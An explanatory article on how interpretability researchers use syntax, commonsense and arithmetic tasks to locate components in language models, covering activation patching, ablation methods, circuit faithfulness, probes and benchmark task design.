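# Syntax, commonsense and arithmetic tasks for locating components inside language models

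## How a task is used to find the parts of a model that perform it

Localization is the search for the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. A language model predicts how a text continues, using millions or billions of numbers adjusted automatically during training. Nobody assigned those numbers to grammar or arithmetic, so researchers cannot look up which of them do what. They instead pick a task the model does well, such as making a verb agree with its subject, drawing a commonsense conclusion or adding two numbers, and test which parts make the difference between the right answer and a wrong one. This work is often called probing, although many researchers reserve that word for training small classifiers on a model's internal activity.

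The search starts from a localization task. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) list its parts: clean inputs, a corrupted version of each, the expected answers, and a score that can change by small amounts. The corrupted version, or counterfactual input, is a near copy of the clean input that calls for a different answer. Their example is subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are" and "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would answer "is" to both.

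### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the model's layers update in turn. Each layer has a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. A head brings information from other positions, normally earlier ones, to the current position, and an MLP block transforms the information at a single position. Each computes a vector from the current contents of the stream and adds it to the stream instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

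In the agreement example, the final position is "cabinet", three words after "keys". To give "are" a higher probability than "is", the model must move the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet". Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must carry it.

Every output is added to the stream, so the input to any part of the model is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts. A researcher can therefore draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, but they can also be single neurons or whole layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for such work, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and, by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), 32,491 edges. That count treats each head as having three separate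 inputs, two that determine which positions it attends to and one that supplies what it copies.

### Patching one head

The usual score for the agreement task is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Run | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys on the cabinet" (clean) | 16.0 | 13.0 | +3.0 |
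| "The key on the cabinet" (counterfactual) | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2.0 |
| Clean input, one head patched | 15.2 | 13.7 | +1.5 |

The bottom row comes from activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains step by step. The researcher runs the model on "The key on the cabinet" and stores the output of one head, then runs it on "The keys on the cabinet", replaces that head's output with the stored one, and lets all later components compute as usual. In the table, the score drops by 1.5, from 3.0 to 1.5. The scores for the two unpatched inputs differ by 5.0, so this head accounts for 30 per cent of the gap. The researcher repeats the procedure for every other head and MLP block and averages the results over many sentence pairs.

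Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Some components encode that the sentence is in English, or that a verb comes next. Their outputs are much the same for "key" and "keys", so swapping them changes little. The logit difference is similarly unaffected by a component that raises "are" and "is" equally, but it does reflect partial effects. The patched model in the table still prefers "are", so counting only right and wrong answers would have shown no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this score to the alternatives, but they advise checking the two logits separately because a patch that merely damages the model tends to make all the logits more similar. On the counterfactual input, that would raise the score from −2.0 towards zero, which looks like a partial recovery of "are".

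### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda use the term "noising" for putting a head's counterfactual activity into a clean run. This tests necessity, because if the score falls, the model needed the head's usual output. Denoising tests sufficiency, meaning whether the head's plural signal is enough by itself to bring "are" back. The researcher feeds in "The key on the cabinet" and gives the head the output it had for "The keys on the cabinet". If the score rises from −2.0 to −1.2, the head has restored 0.8 logits, although noising the same head removed 1.5.

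Such mismatches are normal, and two toy cases show how they arise. In the first, two heads each bring a plural signal to "cabinet", and a later MLP block raises "are" only when both signals arrive. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising either head has no effect, because the other still signals a singular. In the second, the MLP block responds to either signal alone. Noising one head has no effect, because the other still supplies the signal, while denoising one head fully restores "are". A researcher who only noises or only denoises can therefore miss both heads and find only the MLP block.

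Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Some heads stay idle on a task until another head fails, then replace part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution. The original head's effect was still detectable, but it measured roughly a third of its true size.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablation is any removal of a component's contribution. Later components take its output vector as input, so the researcher has to replace that vector with another one. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation, the noising patch described above, uses its output on the matched counterfactual.

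Suppose that, along one direction, a head's output is 6.5 after a plural subject, 5.5 after a singular one and 6.0 on average. The subject's grammatical number then changes the output by 1.0. Counterfactual ablation moves the output from 6.5 to 5.5, which replaces the plural signal with the singular one. Mean ablation moves it to 6.0, which removes the plural signal without adding a singular one. Zero ablation moves it by 6.5, to a value that the head may never have produced, and later components may never have received, during training. The model may well then give a wrong answer, but that error would be only weak evidence that the head is involved in agreement.

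Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two effects. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that no training input produced. To estimate spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage and compared the usual methods against it on GPT-2 small. They used a well-known task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1 per cent of the damage caused by zeros and 33.0 per cent of the damage caused by the mean. Since no constant carries information about the particular input, the excess damage must come from spoofing.

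For localization, the ranking of components matters more than the size of the damage, and zero ablation also distorts the ranking. Its ranking correlated at 0.590 with the one from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resampling. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable yardstick because it only sets a component to values the component would take on some input, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for localization methods. However, somebody has to write a well-matched counterfactual for every input, which is easy for "keys" and "key" but hard for less well-defined abilities. Li and Janson add that the replacement still depends on the original sentence and can leak useful information about it.

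Mean, resample and counterfactual ablation also leave much of the information in place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation remove the information that varies across the inputs and preserve what stays constant. If every sentence in the set has the form "The … on the …", the ablated components still supply that form.

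### From single edges to a circuit

To learn how the important heads work together, researchers look for a circuit, a small subgraph of components and edges that is supposed to account for the model's behaviour on the task. Patching a head's output changes what every later component receives. Patching an edge is more precise because it sends the counterfactual output to only one later component, while the others still receive the normal output.

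Scoring an edge exactly means patching it, running the model and recording the change in the logit difference. With the 500 sentence pairs per task that Hanna and colleagues used in 2025, scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take more than 16 million runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute. The ACDC procedure, described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), does use real patching. It works through the graph and deletes each edge that barely changes the output when patched. On models with billions of parameters, most researchers estimate the scores instead.

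The most common estimate is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024. For an edge from component u to a later component v, the score is

score(u → v) = [z′(u) − z(u)] · average over k = 1 … T of ∇ᵥ m(x′ + (k/T)(x − x′))

Here z(u) is the output of u on the clean input and z′(u) is its output on the counterfactual. The task score m is the logit difference in this case, and its gradient ∇ᵥ m is the rate at which it changes as the input to v changes. The vectors of the clean and counterfactual tokens are x and x′, and T is the number of steps between them. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by the rate at which the logit difference changes with v's input. If u's output would shift by −2 along some direction, and each unit along it adds 0.25 to the logit difference, the predicted effect of patching the edge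 is −0.5.

The averaging corrects a weakness in the older method, edge attribution patching, which takes the gradient at the clean input alone. Suppose the score is a probability and the model already gives "are" 99 per cent. A tiny change to any message hardly moves the score, so the gradient is close to zero and the edge looks useless, even though replacing the whole message would flip the verb. EAP-IG measures the gradient at several blends of "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", including some where neither verb is clearly more probable. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, so a handful of forward and backward passes can score every edge. The scores are less accurate as predictions of the edges' true effects than as a ranking of the edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP-IG circuits recover the model's accuracy far less well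 than ACDC circuits of the same size.

The researcher keeps the top-ranked edges, which form the circuit. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so the circuit can include edges that push strongly towards "is" as well as those that push towards "are". To test the circuit, the researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet", leaving the circuit's edges with their normal activity and giving all the others their activity from "The key on the cabinet". Circuits generally contain no more than 5 per cent of a model, so nearly all the activity in this run comes from the sentence with the singular subject. The model will therefore answer "is" unless the circuit contains the edges that matter for agreement.

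Faithfulness puts the result on a scale:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

The whole model scores m on the clean input. With counterfactual activity on every edge, it scores m_0, the same as when it runs on the counterfactual input. The circuit's score, m_C, is measured with counterfactual activity on all edges outside the circuit. In the running example, m is 3.0 and m_0 is −2.0. A circuit that scores 2.5 has F = 4.5 / 5.0 = 0.9, so it preserves 90 per cent of the gap in score between the two inputs. Hanna and colleagues accept the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85, because the last few per cent would require many more edges that each contribute very little.

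F can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not a true percentage. A circuit that scores −2.5 has F = −0.1 because it favours "is" even more than the full model does on "The key on the cabinet". A circuit that scores 3.5 has F = 1.1, higher than the full model, which suggests that it leaves out edges that work against the right answer. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, warn about small denominators. A stray 0.1 in m_C moves F by 0.02 when the clean and counterfactual scores are 5.0 apart, but by 0.5 when they are 0.2 apart.

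Whether an F above 1 is desirable depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers want the components that help the model succeed, while others want every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones, and that both groups call their measure faithfulness. The benchmark therefore has one measure that rewards high values of F and another that penalises any distance from 1. Both cover a range of circuit sizes so that the result does not depend on a single cut-off.

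Faithfulness tests sufficiency only in the limited sense that the circuit is enough to turn "is" into "are" while the rest of the model still supplies everything the two sentences share. To test necessity, a researcher ablates the circuit and checks whether the preference for "are" disappears. Hanna and colleagues want a circuit to pass both tests, since ablating only some of the parts behind a behaviour can be enough to destroy it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure, and that seemingly minor changes to the procedure considerably shifted the faithfulness of a given circuit.

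### Evidence from classifiers and localizers

Two other methods record the model's activity without changing its computation. In the older one, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from that activity. For agreement, they would record the residual stream at "cabinet" in thousands of sentences and train the probe to tell plural subjects from singular ones. High accuracy shows that information about the subject's number is present at that point.

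Even this modest conclusion needs a check, because a classifier can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a language model that predates the large transformers. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, the classifier can only memorise them. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. A simpler linear classifier reached 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the first classifier and 26.0 for the linear one.

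The correction can change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear classifiers read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to each word's identity being easier to recover from the first layer, which makes memorising easier. Researchers still use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, gives the same formula, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position,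 and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, the plural signal at "cabinet" might affect a later pronoun but not the verb.

A localizer is a contrast between two sets of stimuli that picks out the units responding most differently to them. It comes from brain imaging and needs no training. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, participants in a scanner read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords such as "bizby" and "midaral". Both involve seeing and reading, so subtracting the response to nonwords from the response to sentences leaves mostly the response to understanding language. The standard next step, which *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* follows, is to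 take each of five broad areas and keep the 10 per cent of its voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that respond most strongly to language.

The same method works on a language model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) contrasts grammatical sentences with ungrammatical counterparts, compares the size of each unit's activation in the two conditions with a t-test, and keeps the top 1 per cent. This identifies units that respond differently to the two kinds of sentence, but doesn't show that they help the model perform the task. For example, a unit may react to "The keys on the cabinet is" because the verb is unexpected, yet play no part in choosing a verb.

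Researchers sometimes try to close this gap by ablating the units that a localizer selects. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues set to zero the units that distinguished sentences from nonword lists. This harmed the model, and they concluded that they had found a language network. Hanna and colleagues dispute the inference. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for large differences tends to select them. Even rounding the values of these neurons ruins a model's performance, so zeroing them would ruin it even if they had nothing to do with language. A t-test weakens the objection a little because it divides each difference by its variability, so a unit cannot qualify on size alone. Setting units to zero is still a problem, and patching in the activations that the same units show on nonword lists would have been a fairer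 test.

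## What a task must be like to show where a model performs it

The agreement task suits localization unusually well because "keys" and "key" differ in one respect and the answer is a single short word. Many tasks that measure an ability well are much less useful for finding the components behind it. A school science question can show whether a model knows some science, but it rarely has a near copy with a different answer that a researcher could patch from.

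### Six useful properties

A localization task needs a minimal contrast, which is a clean input and a counterfactual that differ, as far as possible, only in what the researcher wants to trace. For example, "France, whose capital," and "Italy, whose capital," differ only in the country, and their answers are "Paris" and "Rome". Hanna and colleagues use this pair, but they also use a task without a minimal contrast. Its prompt lists coloured objects on a table and asks for the colour of one of them, and the counterfactual changes both the colours and the object asked about. Patching then cannot separate the components that track colours from those that track the object asked about. The two inputs should also have the same number of tokens, or a patch will insert activity from one word at the position of a different word.

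The task's answer should be short, ideally a single token, and its score should be able to change by small amounts. After "Maria said that", the score can be the logit difference between "she" and "he". The question "Why do people wear coats in winter?" has no such score, because good answers vary in wording and length, and a patch might change the first word without changing the meaning. A task can have several right answers if the researcher can list them. After "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18", any two-digit ending above 42 is correct, so Hanna and colleagues subtract the total probability of all other endings from the total probability of the correct ones.

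The model must also be able to do the task, preferably on the counterfactuals as well as the clean inputs. GPT-2 small usually prefers "Mary" to "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification (IOI). But the same model got essentially no two-digit additions right when Mueller and colleagues tested it, so an addition circuit in GPT-2 small would describe how it produces wrong answers. Occasionally researchers do want to explain wrong answers, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong.

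Known intermediate variables are quantities that the model would have to compute to reach the answer if it solved the task in the expected way. In 27 + 64, one of them is the carry from the ones column. A researcher who thinks that a component holds the carry can predict that patching in its value from a sum without a carry would change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers can't make a comparable prediction for "France, whose capital," because there is no agreed list of steps between the country and "Paris".

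A fifth property is that the task separates the ability from the wording and the answer format. Mueller and colleagues pose their sums in six ways, some in words and some in symbols, so a component that matters in all six probably doesn't depend on the word "plus". Multiple-choice questions lack this property because the model has to find the right option's letter as well as the option itself. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 73 per cent right when the options had the letters A to D, but 26 per cent when the same questions had random letters such as D, H, M and E. Llama-3.1 8B fell only from 93 to 86 per cent, so the same format can cause little of the difficulty for one model and most of it for another.

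Finally, a task needs many examples with controlled variation. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates, 100 single-token first names and 20 common single-token words for places and objects, so researchers can change the names and keep everything else the same. ARC, the source of the science questions, has about 7,500 questions, but each has its own wording and length, so researchers cannot vary one feature at a time.

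Controlled variation also shows when an average is misleading. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found preserves 87 per cent of the logit difference on average. When Miller and colleagues measured individual sentences, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. They also found that the circuit did consistently better when the repeated name came first in the opening clause ("John and Mary") than when it came second.

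### How the counterfactual changes the task

Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple procedure solves it: list the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. They traced this procedure to groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small. Duplicate token heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

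A researcher can corrupt the sentence by replacing the second "John" with a random name or with "Mary". A random name gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", where no name appears twice and Mary and John are equally reasonable recipients. Comparing this version with the original picks out components that register a repetition. Using "Mary" instead keeps a repetition but makes "John" the right answer. Patching then finds heads that signal which name appears twice, but misses heads that signal only that some name does, because their output is the same for the original and corrupted sentences.

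Researchers call both versions IOI. Hanna et al. and Mueller et al. use a random name to find circuits, although Mueller et al. point out that choosing the right recipient over a random name is a different task from producing the right recipient. Wang et al. replaced all three names with unrelated ones when they computed average activations for ablation. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name appears twice, which helps the model.

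One of their experiments shows how much the choice matters. The S-inhibition heads could identify "John" by the name itself or by its place in the opening clause. To separate these two possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all four heads with their output on other sentences and measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The sentences below are examples of the six conditions, and the scores are averages over many sentences.

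| Sentence supplying the heads' output | Repeated name | Its place in the opening clause | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Swapped | Original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | Original | Swapped | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice …, Bob gave | Unrelated | Swapped | −1.96 |
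| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Swapped | Swapped | −3.16 |

The scores roughly follow a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · place + 0.99 · name

Each variable is 1 for the original value and −1 for the swapped one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Place therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. A researcher who substituted only unrelated names would measure the four heads' effect as 1.10 logits, whereas swapping both signals changes the score by 6.71.

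"John and Mary …, John gave" has the same right answer as the original sentence, but patching in the heads' output from it makes the model score "John" above the right answer on average. A counterfactual that keeps the same answer can be better for testing one intermediate variable than one that changes the answer, as long as the researcher can predict the patch's effect.

The ablation method also helps define the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they know exactly how it works. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the position of each character. The positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can do without that edge under resample ablation but needs it under zero ablation. An earlier evaluation had searched for circuits with resample ablation but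 compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, which made three search methods look faulty. Once Miller and colleagues matched the ablations, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. It is up to the researcher to decide whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

### The choice of corruption and score

Much of present practice goes back to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). Zhang and Nanda found that nearly every earlier paper had its own way of corrupting inputs and scoring the result. They compared the common choices on factual recall, IOI and several other tasks, patching from clean inputs into corrupted ones, sometimes in several neighbouring layers at once.

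One common method adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". The alternative replaces those words with a comparable phrase of the same length, as in "The Colosseum is in". On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16, matching an influential earlier claim about where models process facts. With replacement, the peak was between a fifth and a half as high. But noise does not always exaggerate the peak, since replacement gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

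Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation, and their IOI results support this. On clean sentences, the name movers place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names reverses their roles but leaves the attention pattern intact. Adding noise splits the attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovers 0.49 of the logit difference after noise, but 1.04, slightly more than all of it, after a swap. Noise also makes one head that helps with IOI appear harmful.

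The choice of score determines whether a researcher can find components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on IOI, called negative name movers. After a swap, the original answer has an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which meant a drop of about 0.027. Restoring one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it when they used probability as the score. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

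The choice of which word to corrupt also matters. Changing the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while changing the two names in the opening clause let almost every method find all three. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different words in turn, replacing words instead of adding noise wherever a comparable word exists, and scoring with the logit difference. Mueller and colleagues cite them for their choice of score. Hanna and colleagues, however, use differences in probability for four of their ten tasks. Zhang and Nanda's results are weaker evidence about larger models, since they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters, and about patching in the other direction.

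### The tasks in the MIB benchmark

For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues needed tasks that would suit many localization methods and several models. They looked for a range of reasoning types, difficulty levels and answer formats. They chose IOI and two-digit arithmetic because researchers had already studied both extensively. They added multiple-choice questions and ARC, which researchers had studied less, because they worried that methods tuned to the same few tasks might not work on others.

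The multiple-choice questions are synthetic and need no outside knowledge. One prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, a question about what colour a box is, and four colours labelled A to D. ARC has the same format but uses real primary-school science questions, divided into an easy and a challenge set. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when it could produce any token.

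| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC easy | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71 | 92 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 79 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83 | 100 | 65 | 43 | 79 | 59 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99 | 100 | 37 | 29 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-2 small | 92 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The largest model has the lowest IOI score, but it does not confuse the names. All four models scored 100 per cent when Mueller and colleagues compared only the two names in the sentence. When the model may produce any token, reasonable continuations of "gave a drink to", such as "the" or "his", count as errors. The comparison between names is closer to the logit difference, so a score of 71 per cent does not rule out finding a circuit. GPT-2 small, however, fails at multiple choice. Even when only the four listed letters counted, it scored 30 per cent on the colour questions and 23 per cent on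 both ARC sets, about what guessing would achieve.

Different scoring rules also make accuracies hard to compare between studies. For GPT-2 small on IOI, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues report 99.3 per cent, but they required only that "Mary" score higher than "John".

MIB has arithmetic circuit scores only for Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues left out Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 because these models split numbers into separate digits, although Gemma-2's accuracy alone would make it a plausible model for studying addition. GPT-2 small represents an answer such as 91 as one token but cannot add.

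With 27 + 64 = 91 as the clean input and 42 + 29 = 71 as the counterfactual, the score in Llama-3.1 is the logit difference between "91" and "71". Gemma-2 instead produces "9" and then "1". Comparing "9" with "7" at the first step tests only the tens digit. The second step cannot distinguish the answers because both end in "1". If the answers were 91 and 94, the first step would be uninformative instead. The input at the second step also already contains the first digit, so the model is solving a different problem. A researcher could score one digit at a time, but the result would not be comparable with the whole-number score in Llama-3.1. A separate MIB test, which looks for a carry variable, does include Gemma-2.

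Some of the benchmark's counterfactuals change more of the prompt than necessary. For arithmetic, Mueller and colleagues mainly replace both numbers at random, which changes every digit and often the carry, so patching can pick up any component that handles either number. They also supply counterfactuals that change a single digit.

The ARC questions have no common template, so the counterfactuals only reorder the options or change their labels. In one example, the clean input and the counterfactual both ask how a tiger gets its stripes, with the same four options in a different order. Whatever the model recalls while reading the question is the same in both. Patching will therefore mostly show how the model finds the right option and gives its letter, and reveal much less about its knowledge of tigers.

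### Do results from artificial tasks carry over?

These requirements favour short, regular sentences, and a circuit found on such sentences may not describe what the model does with ordinary text. In most of the IOI templates, two people are in some place and one gives the other an object. Wang and colleagues broke this pattern by adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appear twice. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 per cent of these cases, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. A reader would have no trouble with either version, so the circuit's procedure is a shortcut that works because of how the templates are built.

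The same experiment gives some support to artificial tasks, because Wang and colleagues used what they knew of the circuit to design sentences that would make the model fail. If their finding had described only the templates, they would have had no reason to expect the failure. They concede that somebody could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that their analysis does not explain why the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary".

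Their broader reply is a comparison with model organisms in biology, where close study of one species leads to discoveries that apply to many. The evidence that findings about individual components apply more widely is fairly good. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the head's five strongest outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The duplicate token heads also responded to repetitions in strings of random tokens. However, a head's role in one task may not be its only role. Earlier research had identified induction heads as heads that continue a repeated sequence, but in IOI they help to signal where the repeated name first appeared.

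The evidence for the whole circuit is weaker, because the circuit fits many individual sentences badly even within the templates. Uncontrolled tasks would not solve this. ARC, for example, lacks the counterfactuals that would isolate the knowledge it tests, because its questions come from real exams. A better approach is to use a controlled task to find components and then test them on sentences that break the pattern, as Wang and colleagues did with the extra "Mary". Mueller and colleagues take a smaller step by keeping a private set of IOI sentences with new names and objects.

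### Three items compared

The syntax item, "The keys on the cabinet", easily has the first two properties. A researcher can score it by logit difference or, like Hanna and colleagues, compare the total probabilities of plural and singular verbs. All five models they studied do the task well. The main intermediate variable is the number of the subject, which can be distinguished from the number of the nearest noun because "keys" is plural and "cabinet" is singular. The format is no obstacle because the model only has to continue a sentence. Researchers can make new examples from just a list of nouns and a few prepositions.

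The commonsense item is a Winograd pair, two sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The prompt "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big. Here, 'it' means the" should continue with "trophy". If "small" replaces "big", it should continue with "suitcase". The contrast is as small as in the syntax item. The score can be a logit difference if the tokenizer does not split either noun into pieces that complicate the comparison. Accuracy has to be high on both versions, because a model that always answered "trophy" would get half of them right.

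The other three properties are harder to satisfy. There is no agreed list of steps to test. The model might compare the sizes of an object and its container, or it might simply associate trophies with "big". The final words of the prompt add a second task, since the model also has to interpret them as a question about a pronoun. New examples are hard to produce. Replacing the trophy and the suitcase with other objects and containers gives many sentences, but they all test the same piece of knowledge. Testing a new piece usually requires writing a new pair by hand.

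The arithmetic prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is" gives a researcher the most control over what changes. Replacing 27 with 28 changes the answer from 91 to 92 and keeps the carry. Replacing it with 24 gives 88 and removes the carry. Models differ in whether they represent the answer as a single token and whether they get it right. Column addition suggests intermediate variables to look for, such as the carry, although a model may add in some other way. The same sum can appear in words or symbols, and a short program can list every pair of one-digit and two-digit numbers.

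| Property | Syntax: "The keys on the cabinet" | Commonsense: the trophy and the suitcase | Addition: "The sum of 27 and 64 is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal contrast | One word changes the verb | One word changes the referent, but also word associations | One digit can change the answer with or without changing the carry |
| Short answer and continuous score | Yes | Usually, if the nouns are single tokens | Yes if the model treats a number as one token |
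| Model can do it | Usually, even with modest models | Needs checking on both versions of each pair | Varies: 0 to 96 per cent in MIB |
| Known intermediate variables | Number of the subject | No agreed steps | Digit sums and the carry, if the model uses them |
| Separate from wording and format | Largely, since the model just continues a sentence | Weakly, since the prompt must ask about the pronoun | Yes, with both words and symbols |
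| Many controlled examples | Easy to generate | Easy to multiply, hard to make varied | Every combination available |

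## Syntax tasks and what they have located

Subject-verb agreement sentences come closest to ideal for locating components, and much of grammar shares their advantages. Changing one word can change which later word is correct while leaving the meaning nearly the same. For example, "The author near the senators" continues with "is", while "The authors near the senators" continues with "are". Linguists have also worked out which words depend on which, so a researcher knows before the experiment where the relevant information starts and where it has to end up.

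Most of the work uses three kinds of dependency. In subject–verb agreement, the verb matches its subject in number, and the hardest sentences have a noun of the other number, called an attractor, between the subject and the verb. A negative polarity item is a word such as "any" or "ever" that needs a context such as a negation or a question, and the word that creates this context is called the licensor. In a filler-gap dependency, a phrase near the front of a clause (the filler) is interpreted in a later, empty position (the gap). In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so no other object can follow.

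| Dependency | Prompt | Next word | Changed prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an intervening noun | The author near the senators | is | The authors near the senators | are |
| Negative polarity | No athlete that loved the ministers has landed | any | The athlete that loved the ministers has landed | some |
| Filler-gap | The man knows who the teacher liked | (full stop) | The man knows that the teacher liked | her |

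In the polarity pair, grammar rules out "any" after the changed prompt but allows "some" after both prompts, so a logit difference between the two words partly measures something other than grammaticality. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the probability of "any" across the two prompts.

### Where the sentences come from

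Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg set the pattern in 2016, when they tested whether LSTMs give the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in difficult sentences. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) report in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that the test sentences combined words the model had not seen together in training.

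BLiMP and SyntaxGym followed in 2020 and cover many more kinds of grammar. BLiMP has 1,000 automatically generated sentence pairs for each of 67 English phenomena, which are grouped into 12 categories. Each pair contains a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. SyntaxGym is smaller, with fewer than 50 items in each test suite, but it divides every sentence into labelled regions such as subject, preposition and verb. Each item comes in several versions that differ only in the feature being tested.

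*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) bases its benchmark for localization methods on SyntaxGym, even though BLiMP has many more examples, because it needs pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. In a BLiMP-style pair such as "The author near the senators is" and "The author near the senators are", the sentences are identical up to the verb. The model's activity is therefore identical up to that point too, and a patch made there would change nothing. At the verb, the activity differs, but part of the difference may be the model's response to an error. Two grammatical prompts that call for different verbs avoid both problems.

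SyntaxGym's version of this item has four sentences, two of them ungrammatical. Arora and colleagues kept the two grammatical sentences and gave both the same intervening noun. They treated the labelled regions as slots and mixed words from different items. This produced enough pairs to train a method on 400 and test it on another 100. CausalGym has 29 such tasks, 28 adapted from SyntaxGym and one new task on gender agreement.

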